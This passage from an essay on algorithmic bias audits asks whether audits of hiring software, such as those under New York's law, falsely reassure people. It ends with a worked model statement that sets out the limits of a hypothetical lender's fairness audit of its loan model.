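Good evidence supports the first three steps. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that unverifiable claims to have audited a system may worsen harm. It describes how critics accused HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, of misrepresenting an outside audit and keeping the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement. When New York's law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", although the law doesn't require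 this. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

The last step, that people become less careful after reading an audit, has less direct support because none of these studies measured it. It is plausible, particularly for a busy manager who sees a green dashboard, but an audit might also draw attention to a risk that people had ignored.

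The main reply is that a clear standard and fuller disclosure would remedy misleading audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends both, along with a formal system for evaluating auditors. New York's experience partly supports this. Gerchick and colleagues could show how fragile the published ratios were because the law made employers disclose how many applicants had missing data. Because the audits were public, the state's auditors could find the violations that the city had missed. If there had been no law, companies could have made the same claims about their tools without publishing anything that could be checked. Private audits sometimes help too. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

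But disclosure helps only if someone who can understand the documents reads them. A team of six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and deciphering the New York audits, and a job applicant cannot do that. If a company publishes no audit, disclosure doesn't help unless a regulator pursues the company.

The critics are right that an audit can falsely reassure readers when auditors announce a verdict, such as "passed" or "free of bias", without saying what they could have missed. Such verdicts deserve almost no weight. The objection is much weaker when auditors state the audit's limits as prominently as its findings, because readers are then less likely to be falsely reassured. If a company refuses to state those limits, critics have good reason to assume the worst.

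### A model statement for the lender

A team that had to settle for a good-enough audit (satisficing) can still describe it exactly. Suppose the lender surveyed its past applicants and learned the race of 3,040 of them. Among those who had repaid a loan, 90 belonged to group B and 2,070 did not. The new model would approve 67 of the 90 (74%) and 1,656 of the 2,070 (80%). The difference is not statistically significant, so the lender could truthfully write that it found no significant evidence of bias. The following statement is more useful to the people deciding whether to launch.

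> The lender's own staff audited version 12 of the loan model over four weeks, at the approval cut-off planned for launch, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. The team tested whether the model approves good borrowers in group B as often as other good borrowers. The approval rate was 6 percentage points lower for group B, but the true gap could be anywhere from 15 points against the group to 4 points in its favour, so the team cannot tell whether the model meets the 5-point limit the lender set before the test. A test of this size would usually find a gap of 13 points or more but could easily miss a smaller one. If the lender had known every past borrower's race, the same test would usually have found a gap of 4 points. The result also assumes that the borrowers who answered the survey are typical of those who did not. A second round of survey letters would have taken three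 weeks, and the head of lending decided against it. The team also read 200 refusal letters and found no wrong reasons, though up to 1.5% of letters could still contain one. The team did not test how the model treats good applicants whom the lender used to reject, because nobody knows which of them would have repaid. It did not report results for women under 25 in group B, because only nine of those who answered had repaid a loan. It did not test the fraud software or loan officers' power to overrule the model, and it has no evidence about applicants in the new region. These findings expire after six months, or as soon as the lender changes the model or its cut-off.
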